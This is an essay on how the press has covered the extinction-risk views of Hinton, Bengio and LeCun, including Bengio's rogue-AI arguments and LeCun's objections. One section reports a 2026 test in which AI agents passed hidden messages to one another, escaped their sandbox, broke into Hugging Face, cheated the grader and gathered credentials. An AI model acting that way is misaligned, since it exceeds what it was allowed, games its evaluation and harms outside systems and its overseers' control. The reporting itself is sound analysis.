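The question came back in October 2024, when Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024), a story in *Fortune*, called him the "front man of alarm" in its headline. The *Jordan Times* reported that he was "still talking of regret rather than success", then quoted him as saying, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again." He added that he was worried about the overall consequences, so the paper did not invent his unease, but saying he would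 do the same again is odd evidence of regret.

He used the same sentence at a press conference in Stockholm that December and this time explained the distinction behind it. As rdnewsNOW reported, he said he had no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. But he thought the work might turn out to be unfortunate, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, and he wished he had thought about safety earlier. The Squamish Chief's headline, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts [sic] of AI safety sooner*, was accurate.

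His answers are consistent, because he can think the research was a reasonable choice given what he knew and still fear that it may end badly. He does blame himself for not paying attention to the danger sooner. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded that same week, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that he could worry about it later, and he pointed out that Turing had seen the problem in the early 1950s. This admission is more interesting than the one in the headlines, because a scientist can accept it without believing that anyone should have abandoned neural networks, and it applies to researchers who are still at work.

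Hinton saw no conflict between accepting the Nobel Prize and warning about AI. When asked how he reconciled the two, he said that AI would be "wonderful" if people could keep it safe, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. On the day of the announcement, he told the Nobel Prize's interviewer by phone that he hoped the award would make him more credible, specifically when he said that chatbots "really do understand what they're saying". The introduction to the published interview described this as a hope that people would take his fears more seriously. He fears these systems partly because he thinks they understand, but a linguist could agree that they understand and still doubt that his fears are justified.

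### His probability of extinction

Interviewers have wanted a probability from Hinton since the CBS interview. He reluctantly gave one when Lazarus pressed him in May 2023, offering what he called a "very sloppy" summary of Blaise Pascal and saying that if there are two alternatives and you have very little understanding of what is going on, "you should say 50 per cent".

This rule is unreliable because the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, each gets 50%. If we split survival into a future where people stay in control and one where machines rule but leave us alive, extinction falls to a third, even though we have learned nothing new about AI. Hinton's 50% described how little he felt he knew and was not an estimate based on evidence about the systems.

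Hinton later suggested 10%, without a time limit. In December 2024 he raised this to between 10% and 20% within the next three decades, a figure that news stories have often repeated since. Comparing that range with the 10% or the 50% doesn't reliably show whether he became more or less alarmed, because he has not published a calculation behind any of the numbers and they don't all cover the same period.

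Hinton's forecast of when AI will become smarter than people is easy to confuse with these figures. In the Nobel interview he gave a 50% chance that it would happen in somewhere between five and 20 years, then joked that since this had been his guess a year earlier, it must now be four to 19. He was much less definite about what would follow, and called people "crazy" if they were sure either that all would be fine or that machines would inevitably take over.

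### Why the story is so powerful

Metz ended his article with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer, saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. "He does not say that anymore," Metz wrote. The line reads like a renunciation, but Metz does not report why Hinton stopped, and Hinton's statement that "I would do the same again" is fairly close to his old answer.

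Others also compared Hinton to Oppenheimer. Lazarus wrote of an "Oppenheimer-style U-turn", and *60 Minutes* cited Oppenheimer as the man who built the atomic bomb and then campaigned against the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer resembles the real Hinton more than the repentant Hinton portrayed in the press. He opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government later took away his security clearance. But in Japan in 1960 he said that he did not regret his part in the technical success of the atomic bomb.

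The older model is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature, recoils from it, loses nearly everyone he loves, and tells his story to an Arctic explorer as a warning against ambition. His authority comes from having made the creature, and the reader believes his remorse because he has suffered so much. Hinton's fear, unlike Victor's, grew out of admiration for his creation, which he still thinks will transform medicine. By his account, Google's language model PaLM shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny, and he concluded that digital intelligence "might just be a much better form of intelligence" than ours.

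The form is useful to a reporter because it makes an abstract argument easy to tell. To judge whether a machine would seek power, readers have to think about goals and subgoals and whether engineers can control them. They can more easily understand that the man who built the machine is afraid of it. They also have less reason to suspect that he is selling something, since he appears to be speaking against his own interest and past. Reporters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate, because a 75-year-old who renounces his life's work is a stronger witness in such a story than one who retires with mixed feelings.

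The technology writer Maria Farrell had criticized a similar story three years earlier in *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020). She described technology executives who have "a sort of religious awakening", start to see their former employers as toxic, and reinvent themselves as experts on taming those companies. Newspapers offer them opinion pieces, publishers offer them book deals, and think tanks find them money. Farrell thought most of them meant well, but she objected to how easily they received attention and scarce resources.

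The name comes from the parable of the prodigal son, who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast. In a follow-up, *Story ate the world. I’m biting back* (2020), Farrell pointed out that the executives skip an essential part of the story, in which the son hits bottom in a pigsty and decides to go home and beg for work as a servant. In a passage quoted in *Read The Prodigal Techbro (The Conversationalist)* (2020), she wrote that the executives go straight from having been part of something bad to being "a moral authority on how to do good", without revelation or remorse. She wished that the "exhausted activists" who never took money from Google or Facebook could have a quarter of the attention the executives get. One of her examples was Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and defends women and dissidents online.

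Farrell also argued in *The Prodigal Techbro* that if insiders who share responsibility keep control of the story, "we artificially narrow the possibilities for where we go next" (quoted in Hoizey, 2020). Someone who helped build a product will tend to propose repairing it rather than ask, as someone who opposed it from the start might, whether we need it at all.

Farrell's account only partly fits Hinton. He was a scientist with a Google title rather than an executive who ran its products, and he kept defending Google instead of calling it toxic. Her point about attention fits him very well. People had argued for decades that AI could end humanity, and others had spent years documenting the damage it already did, but neither group got anything like the coverage he received in one week. His case differs most from her account on remorse. The executives she describes claim moral authority without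 showing remorse, while Hinton said he didn't feel guilty and reporters portrayed him as remorseful anyway.

The obvious defense of the press is that an insider's change of mind is news, while a warning someone has repeated for twenty years is not, even though it may well be correct. In its story on Hinton's departure, the Associated Press wrote that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all sounded alarms about AI, but that "the concerns of insiders" were drawing particular attention. Rothman explained Hinton's importance in much the same way on public radio, saying that Hinton had believed in neural networks when nobody else did, had been right, and was now scared.

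This defense is convincing for May 2023. Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years working on neural networks, he had believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building. He had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he no longer did. His change of mind gives readers some idea of how recent progress looked to a person who understood it well. It doesn't show that he is right about extinction, and it can't explain why reporters were still calling him three years later, long after he had made up his mind.

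### The godfather in 2026

On 16 September 2026, Hinton addressed a closed briefing on AI for US senators, and afterwards told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. Ma (2026) reported this for *Fortune* ten days later in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, along with an interview Hinton had given to the *Atlantic*. The headline quoted his warning that an AI might form subgoals that "cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody was misusing it.

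Hinton did say it, and Ma gives his reasoning. Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in, so they probably didn't want to be killed. Greater intelligence might therefore make us safer, he said, if the system's main concern was our well-being, but at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He also wanted independent evaluators to test models, and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. The headline is accurate about the danger he described but leaves out that he wants development to continue.

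The same thing happened in Chinese. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of a podcast interview of 6 October, also appeared with the claim in its title that humanity may have only a year or two left to prepare. In the interview Hinton was slightly more hopeful about politicians after the briefing, but he noted that the senators who chose to attend were already more worried than the rest of Congress. He favored a system like the one for new medicines, in which companies have to prove that a product is safe before selling it. He also said that AI would not and should not stop, because it is too valuable in science, medicine and education.

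The press sometimes presented Hinton's older remarks as news. In October Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions, and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. The headline of Constantin's (2026) report, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, repeated a comparison Hinton had been making since the day his resignation became public, when he told Lazarus that it was as if aliens had landed and we hadn't noticed because they speak such good English. In November he spoke of "alien beings" again on Channel 4 News, but Kennedy's (2026) headline, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, used the more alarming word "Chernobyl".

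On 3 November, the *Guardian* published the closest thing to a new statement of regret. In *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, Booth (2026) reported Hinton's view that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, and his prediction of a large incident within the next year or so, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. The next day, TechRadar put the quotation in its headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. Both outlets kept the "might", taking more care than most had in 2023. The remark is consistent with what Hinton told Lazarus that year, that the decision may have turned out to be unfortunate. He was judging how things might end, and did not say he should have acted differently.

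Hinton seems "slightly amused" by the name "godfather", according to a May 2026 profile in the series *New Heroes*. Editors now use it for almost anything he says. In 2023 he told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy, but in 2026 Common Dreams used the name in a headline about his opinion of the president, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

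## How did Bengio change his mind, and what did the press make of it?

Bengio went public with his fears before Hinton did. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter that Hinton, then still at Google, declined to sign. Bengio was a university professor, so reporters had no resignation from a company to build a story around. TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio* carries a correction because the magazine first dated his warnings to May, when Hinton's departure became news. Bengio has explained his reasons in long essays on his own website, so we can compare them with the press's accounts.

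### Why he signed the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called for AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, for reasons ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control. Bengio was the first signatory, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton.

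Bengio had known the extinction argument for years. Before 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood this intellectually but still felt good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening.

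When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had been working on for more than two years and had thought would require new ideas. Yet OpenAI had probably changed the basic design little and mainly used more computing power and better data. Bengio cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, "with 90% confidence". That is high confidence given that he had just found he was wrong by decades, particularly in an essay that asks researchers on both sides to be humble.

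He also came to think that AI would not stay at human level for long, because computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can by talking. He saw that somebody could cheaply turn a harmless-looking chatbot into a tool for attacks, or into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. When he started reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to control such an agent.

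Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had persuaded the other, but somewhat weaker than two independent judgments, because they had shared ideas for decades and were reacting to the same few products. Bengio also credits a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 for the point about computers sharing knowledge.

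### The argument in his essays

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Bengio sets out the danger almost as a proof. He defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. He also assumes that a computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass us, since it could copy itself, combine what the copies learn and read the whole internet.

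Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so under these assumptions somebody could build a superintelligence that pursues goals. It would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included human well-being, and no one knows how to guarantee that. Bengio concludes that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles of superintelligence.

Bengio argues that this could happen, and says explicitly that he is not claiming it will. To show why it might, he describes how people could bring it about. In the simplest case, somebody who wants to kill a great many people gives the system that goal. This falls between misuse and loss of control, because a human sets the goal, but once the system pursues it, nobody may be able to stop it. In other cases nobody intends any harm, but armies and companies give their systems more autonomy to beat their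 rivals, and a system adopts a dangerous subgoal. Bengio compares this with corporations, which society tells to maximize profit within the law, but which find loopholes or lobby to change it.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio answers critics one by one. His reply to those who trust in rules expands on the point about loopholes. Suppose engineers give an AI a goal, along with safety instructions in ordinary language. If it can easily achieve the goal while respecting any reasonable reading of the instructions, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a reading that lets it achieve the goal, as a team of tax lawyers would, and a superintelligence would be very good at this.

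Others hope that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones. Bengio answers that this depends on whether attack is easier than defense. Human armies rarely use biological weapons, partly because a virus may infect their own side, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not face that risk. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on any probability, however tiny. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, which isn't tiny. Hinton's estimate of 50% was less well supported, because he had borrowed from Pascal to arrive at it.

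Most of these replies depend on where Bengio puts the burden of proof. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. This is a good reason to pay for safety research, which costs little compared with what companies spend on AI. It is a weaker reason for a pause, which might delay new medicines. Bengio accepts that such losses count, but he would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than take the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could accept everything he says about what is possible and still disagree with that preference.

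Bengio writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, that judging these questions "requires background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI".

### Did he feel lost?

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio "feels 'lost' over life's work". He began his August essay by responding, "this is a statement I never made". By his account, he told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the field, especially those who, like him, had built a career and identity around doing something useful and good.

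*One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), a *Fortune* report on the interview, quotes the same remark and also quotes Bengio as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret* includes this second quotation too. Both writers relied on the BBC, so their reports don't independently confirm that Bengio said these words.

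The two accounts may be compatible. Bengio could have said that he felt lost without saying it was "over life's work", and his own version stops before the disputed sentence. Even if the BBC quoted him correctly, the headline made his feeling sound more definite than the quotation does, since he hedged with "you could say" and went straight on to talk about continuing.

Pringle and Landymore's headlines then changed "lost" to "regret". Pringle quotes nothing from Bengio about regret. Landymore has slightly more basis for the word, since he reports Bengio as saying that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop.

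Bengio did express distress, though. In the same essay that contains the denial, he writes that he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research. He thinks about his grandson, then 20 months old, and on some days wishes he could brush the thoughts away. Soon afterward he told TIME it was like hearing that "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He blames himself more than Hinton does, so he fits the repentant-creator narrative better than Hinton, to whom the press has mostly applied it. Maclean's (2024) told Bengio's story that way, introducing him as someone who had unleashed an innovation and was now trying to tame it.

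Bengio discussed his feelings to explain how intelligent colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly, though few readers of the headlines would guess that. He argues that researchers like to think their work does good, so they find reassuring arguments more attractive than frightening ones. He admits that his own thinking is probably biased too, as he must, because a scientist who has publicly sounded an alarm also has something to lose by changing his mind. Psychology may explain why the two sides are stuck, but we can't use it to decide which is right.

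That October, Bengio discussed attention-grabbing headlines and taboos among AI researchers in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project. The interview's headline, which begins *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), quoted him as saying that "we need a humanity defense organization". The Decoder's summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, put his fears first in its headline, though the one remark it quotes is that regulation could make catastrophes less likely, delay them or limit the damage.

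### Two of the three

On 30 May 2023, the day before the BBC headline, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed keeping it to a sentence. The pause letter had called for a specific policy, which gave people like Hinton a reason not to sign. The new statement included no specific policy or probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

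Hundreds of people signed the warning, including more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament. Most of the first headlines focused on the executives. The *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders", the *Washington Post* to "tech leaders" and Ars Technica to "OpenAI execs", while The Verge put "top AI researchers" ahead of the CEOs. This emphasis made it easy to suspect a publicity exercise or an attempt by companies to shape their own regulation, and critics soon said so. It is harder to suspect Bengio of these motives because he has spent three decades at a university, although he had advised Microsoft and co-founded a startup.

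Bengio and Hinton had now signed the same document, and LeCun had not. This was the source of the repeated claim that two of the three godfathers were alarmed, which couldn't have come from the March letter because only Bengio had signed it. At first, some reports got the count wrong. Pringle opens her article by saying that all three "aren't thrilled" and that the group had turned to warning the industry, but she later reports that LeCun was far less worried and rejected calls for delay.

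"Two of the three" is true, but it sounds like the result of a vote among experts, when the three are simply the people who shared one prize. If ACM had honored Hinton alone, the count would have been one out of one. The formula also counts Turing Award winners inconsistently. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, and Joseph Sifakis, who works on verifying software, had both won the award earlier and both signed, but reporters didn't count them because nobody calls them godfathers of AI. Bengio has used a similar argument himself. In his 2024 essay he wrote that "the three most cited experts" in AI were now worried, without naming them. He can't have meant the three laureates, since the same essay describes LeCun, whom he had faced many times, including at the Munk Debate in Toronto, as holding very different views.

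### From warning to work

In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, Bengio says companies carried on as before after the pause letter, but he credits it with shifting public opinion and getting researchers who had kept quiet for fear of being judged to speak. He helped organize that shift, so his account of it isn't neutral.

Since then Bengio's role has differed a good deal from Hinton's, which consists mostly of talks and interviews. In November 2023 he took charge of what is now the International AI Safety Report, an attempt to do for AI what the UN's climate panel does for global warming. By July 2024 it involved more than 70 experts and a panel representing 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report is meant to summarize the evidence, including where experts disagree, so as chair Bengio has to fairly describe the views of people who think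 he is wrong. For a reporter writing about extinction, this work is a more relevant qualification than his Turing Award.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI. *He's the godfather of AI. Now, he has a bold new plan* (2025) traces the name to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose "zeroth law" forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Bengio told Global News that he wants AI modeled on an idealized scientist, with no goals and no independent access to the world. It would answer questions from engineers and researchers, who would then decide what to do.

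The plan follows from his rogue AI essay, in which he already called a system without agency the safest kind he could imagine. If a machine has no goals, it has no reason to acquire power as a subgoal. But the essay also contains the main objection, that knowing how to build a safe system doesn't stop others from building a dangerous one, and companies have commercial reasons to prefer machines that act.

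Some coverage does lead with this work. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, published in *Fortune* in January, Goldman (2026) reported that Bengio's research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". The press can exaggerate good news too, since "found a fix" is too strong for a research program.

More often, articles put Bengio's fears in the headline and mention his work in the text. Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We're Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*, based on an October 2025 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, mentions LawZero in its first paragraph. Nature's *It keeps me awake at night* reports that he chairs the international panel. When the news agency AFP interviewed him in September 2026, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) included LawZero's CAN$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.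 The browser title of BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) said he "fears robot mutiny". Bengio was talking about software agents that break into networks and manipulate people, and he had written in 2023 that a rogue AI would not need a robot body.

*Fortune* reported Bengio's fears on 1 October 2025 in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The same headline and byline also appeared with the date 12 May 2026, four months after Goldman's story. A reader going by the dates would conclude that Bengio had become more hopeful in January and despaired again by May.

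On 24 November 2026, CBS News published Shaun Raviv's profile *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. According to its summary, Bengio helped bring generative AI into the world and "now he worries society isn't ready for what's coming". In the opening paragraphs, Raviv calls him the most cited scientist alive, names the three godfathers and says that Bengio "helped usher AI into the world". Readers who stop there learn that he helped create AI and is afraid of it, but not that he runs a laboratory trying to make it safe or chairs an international report on the evidence.

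## How did LeCun become the press's usual skeptic of extinction risk?

LeCun became the press's usual skeptic in June 2023, two weeks after Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence warning about extinction and he did not. His employer, Meta, had invited reporters to Paris to see its research, and there he told the BBC that talk of AI as a threat to humanity's existence was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He has given much the same answer since, although AI systems have changed a great deal.

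### From Paris to Seoul

Other reporters soon used the phrase as a reply to everyone who was worried. Two days after the Paris event, *Fortune* published Taylor's (2023) *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, whose headline continued with "but" and LeCun's two words. Heaven quoted the phrase in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* as a sign that the field was split. In July, ABC News wrote that LeCun had made the remark to *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). The magazine had published Heaven's article, but Heaven seems only to have repeated what LeCun had said the week before.

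In October 2024 Christopher Mims profiled LeCun for the *Wall Street Journal*, under a headline about AI being dumber than a cat. Mims asked whether people should fear that AIs would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Mind Matters quotes LeCun's answer: "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S."

By 2026 LeCun was arguing mainly with the heads of AI companies. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said that May in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He called extinction fears "extremely destructive" because some high school students had become depressed after reading that AI would kill everyone. The article ends by suggesting that the truth may lie "somewhere in the middle", but nothing in it supports this, and disagreement about a fact isn't evidence that the answer is halfway between the two sides.

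LeCun's fullest recent interview appeared in *Fortune* on 1 October 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction instead of the incidents. This hardly misrepresents him, since he dismisses both, but someone could be relaxed about extinction and still very concerned about the incidents.

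LeCun also called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded". In Forlini's text the remark comes straight after a complaint that Amodei hides his sympathy for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI, so it isn't clear what LeCun thought Amodei was deluded about. Other outlets picked up the insult within a day or so. Constantin (2026) summarized the interview accurately in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. In Argentina, Bruno's (2026) *Está delirando* ("He's delirious") presented a clash between two world authorities over the future of the planet. The French headline *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* added that Amodei was deluding himself about extinction in particular.

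On 12 October, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction because current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. This time he gave reasons, which 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Those reasons and his explanation of the worst of that summer's incidents are much more useful than the insults for judging whether he is right.

### The Hugging Face incident

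In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked on the test's 898 tasks as agents, meaning that they could run programs and take many steps on their own. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal system, then used flaws in that system to reach the internet and look for the answers. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents three days later, and on 21 July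 the company announced that the agents were its own.

LeCun explains the incidents by saying that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He told Forlini that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

OpenAI's own account supports LeCun's view that basic engineering would have prevented the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what this meant. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees with LeCun about the engineering but draws a different lesson than he does. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility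 while advertising how powerful its products are. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, also argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

The claim that the agents did what people asked is weaker. OpenAI had asked them to solve puzzles inside a sandbox, and it calls the attack a case of "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent wrote in its reasoning that its task was to exploit the test target, not Hugging Face. It paused until another agent told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

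LeCun could reply that a model is "asked" to do whatever its training rewarded. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, explains in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Ann Dooms says in an account published by her university, VUB in Brussels, that the agents had no malicious intentions and that the scoring and detection were inadequate.

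On this reading LeCun is right, but he has also conceded a premise of the extinction argument. That argument is about systems that do what their training rewarded instead of what their makers meant, and it doesn't assume malice. He and the people he calls deluded largely agree on what happened in July, but they disagree about whether engineers can keep fixing such mistakes as the systems become more capable.

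Others thought the important news was the rise in capability. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. He expected people to look back on the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts the breach as documented evidence of a pattern that could lead to loss of control. Three months before LeCun called AI takeover science fiction, the programmer Simon Willison used the same words about the breach in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). He was describing a break-in committed to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than a takeover.

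### What language models lack

LeCun first argues that large language models don't understand the physical world. *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (Clark, 2024) summarizes his view that the models predict the next word well enough to fool us. We are used to thinking that anyone who speaks fluently is intelligent, and a model with an enormous memory can seem to reason when it is repeating what it has read. A cat knows nothing about chemistry but can judge whether it will reach the top of a fence. In Seoul, LeCun said that language models don't reliably grasp physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). A system that can't predict consequences can't plan well, so it is unlikely to outwit humanity.

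LeCun wants to replace them with systems that have a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave. His method hides part of an image and trains the system to predict an abstract description of the missing part rather than every pixel. Given video of a cup sliding off a table, such a system would predict that the cup will fall and probably break, but not the shape of each piece.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence against using this argument as a reason for calm. The agents planned over several days, divided up the work and found flaws that nobody had known about. They didn't need to know how cups fall, because everything happened inside computers. LeCun told Axios in May that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", but in Seoul he partly allowed for such abilities, saying that AI mostly reproduces what people already know except in mathematics and software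 development. Those exceptions are large, and a system would need software skills to break into other computers, copy itself or improve its successors, so software comes up in most accounts of how people might lose control of AI.

His forecasts also need correcting. In June 2023 he predicted that developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported this along with LeCun's admission that people who thought these models unsafe were right: "It's not. But it's also not the future." So part of his reassurance in 2023 was that unsafe systems would soon disappear. Three years later, language models were running as agents at every leading laboratory. In Seoul he said instead that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That may be true, but the July incident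 involved actions.

Even if LeCun is right about what is missing, this argument holds only until machines can understand the world and plan in it, and he is trying to build such machines. If he succeeds, he'll have to rely on his other reasons for not worrying.

### The wish to dominate

His second argument doesn't depend on how capable the systems are. He told the BBC that the fear of a takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". Humans compete for status and power because they evolved in groups where this helped them survive and have children, and machines have no such history. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes a report of LeCun's interview with the *Financial Times*, in which he said that films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to expect a threat, but that intelligent machines would have no reason to compete with us.

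This is a good argument against the *Terminator* scenario, because intelligence and ambition are different things, and many brilliant people have no wish to run anything. But Hinton and Bengio argue only that power is useful for almost any goal, so anyone answering them has to explain why a capable planner would not seek it.

OpenAI's investigation found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting things that might help the group, such as credentials and wider access. Nobody had asked them to, and they had no evolutionary past. The example is small and messy, since the agents also got in one another's way and had learned some of these habits in training. LeCun can fairly say that different training would have produced different behavior, but it is harder for him to say that machines have no reason to seek power, because these agents sought a limited kind of it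 to help their group.

### Limits built into the machine

LeCun's answer is to build the right limits into the machine. He told the *Financial Times* that designers could give AI a "moral character", and in a 2022 paper he had described a design that might do this. Given a goal, the machine would use its world model to predict the outcomes of several possible plans. It would then assign each outcome a penalty, which is larger the further the outcome falls short of the goal and larger still if it breaks a built-in rule. The machine would carry out the plan with the smallest penalty. Engineers would fix the rules in advance, and the machine could not unlearn them. A chatbot has no comparable rules, only tendencies that training has strengthened or weakened.

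Belshaw called the idea of encoding moral character "laughable" because people so easily get around the safeguards on language models. LeCun agrees about language models but is proposing something else, so the objection doesn't apply to his idea.

A better objection is that someone has to write the rules as quantities a computer can calculate, and the machine searches for plans that score well. Suppose a household robot receives a large penalty for every injury its cameras record. It can avoid the penalty by preventing injuries or by pointing its cameras at the wall. Engineers would notice and correct that mistake, but a more capable planner will search more possibilities and find mistakes they didn't foresee. This is Bengio's point about tax lawyers, and it applies more directly to LeCun's design than to a chatbot, because his design consists entirely of searching for the plan with the lowest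 penalty. The limits also depend on the world model, because a plan carries no penalty if the machine fails to predict that it will hurt someone.

LeCun's design could still work, and rules that a machine can't unlearn might well be safer than what companies use now. But the design is a research plan, so people who say that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence can accept that it is promising without changing their minds.

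### The jet engine

His favorite comparison comes from his father's profession, aeronautical engineering. He told Kahn in 2023 that asking people to discuss the safety of superhuman AI today is like asking someone in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. The idea would have sounded terrifying, but careful engineering made jets one of the most reliable technologies we have. He suggested that Hinton and Bengio might have a failure of imagination. In Seoul he went further, saying that developing AI is safer than building a jet, given suitable safety standards. He said that no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields.

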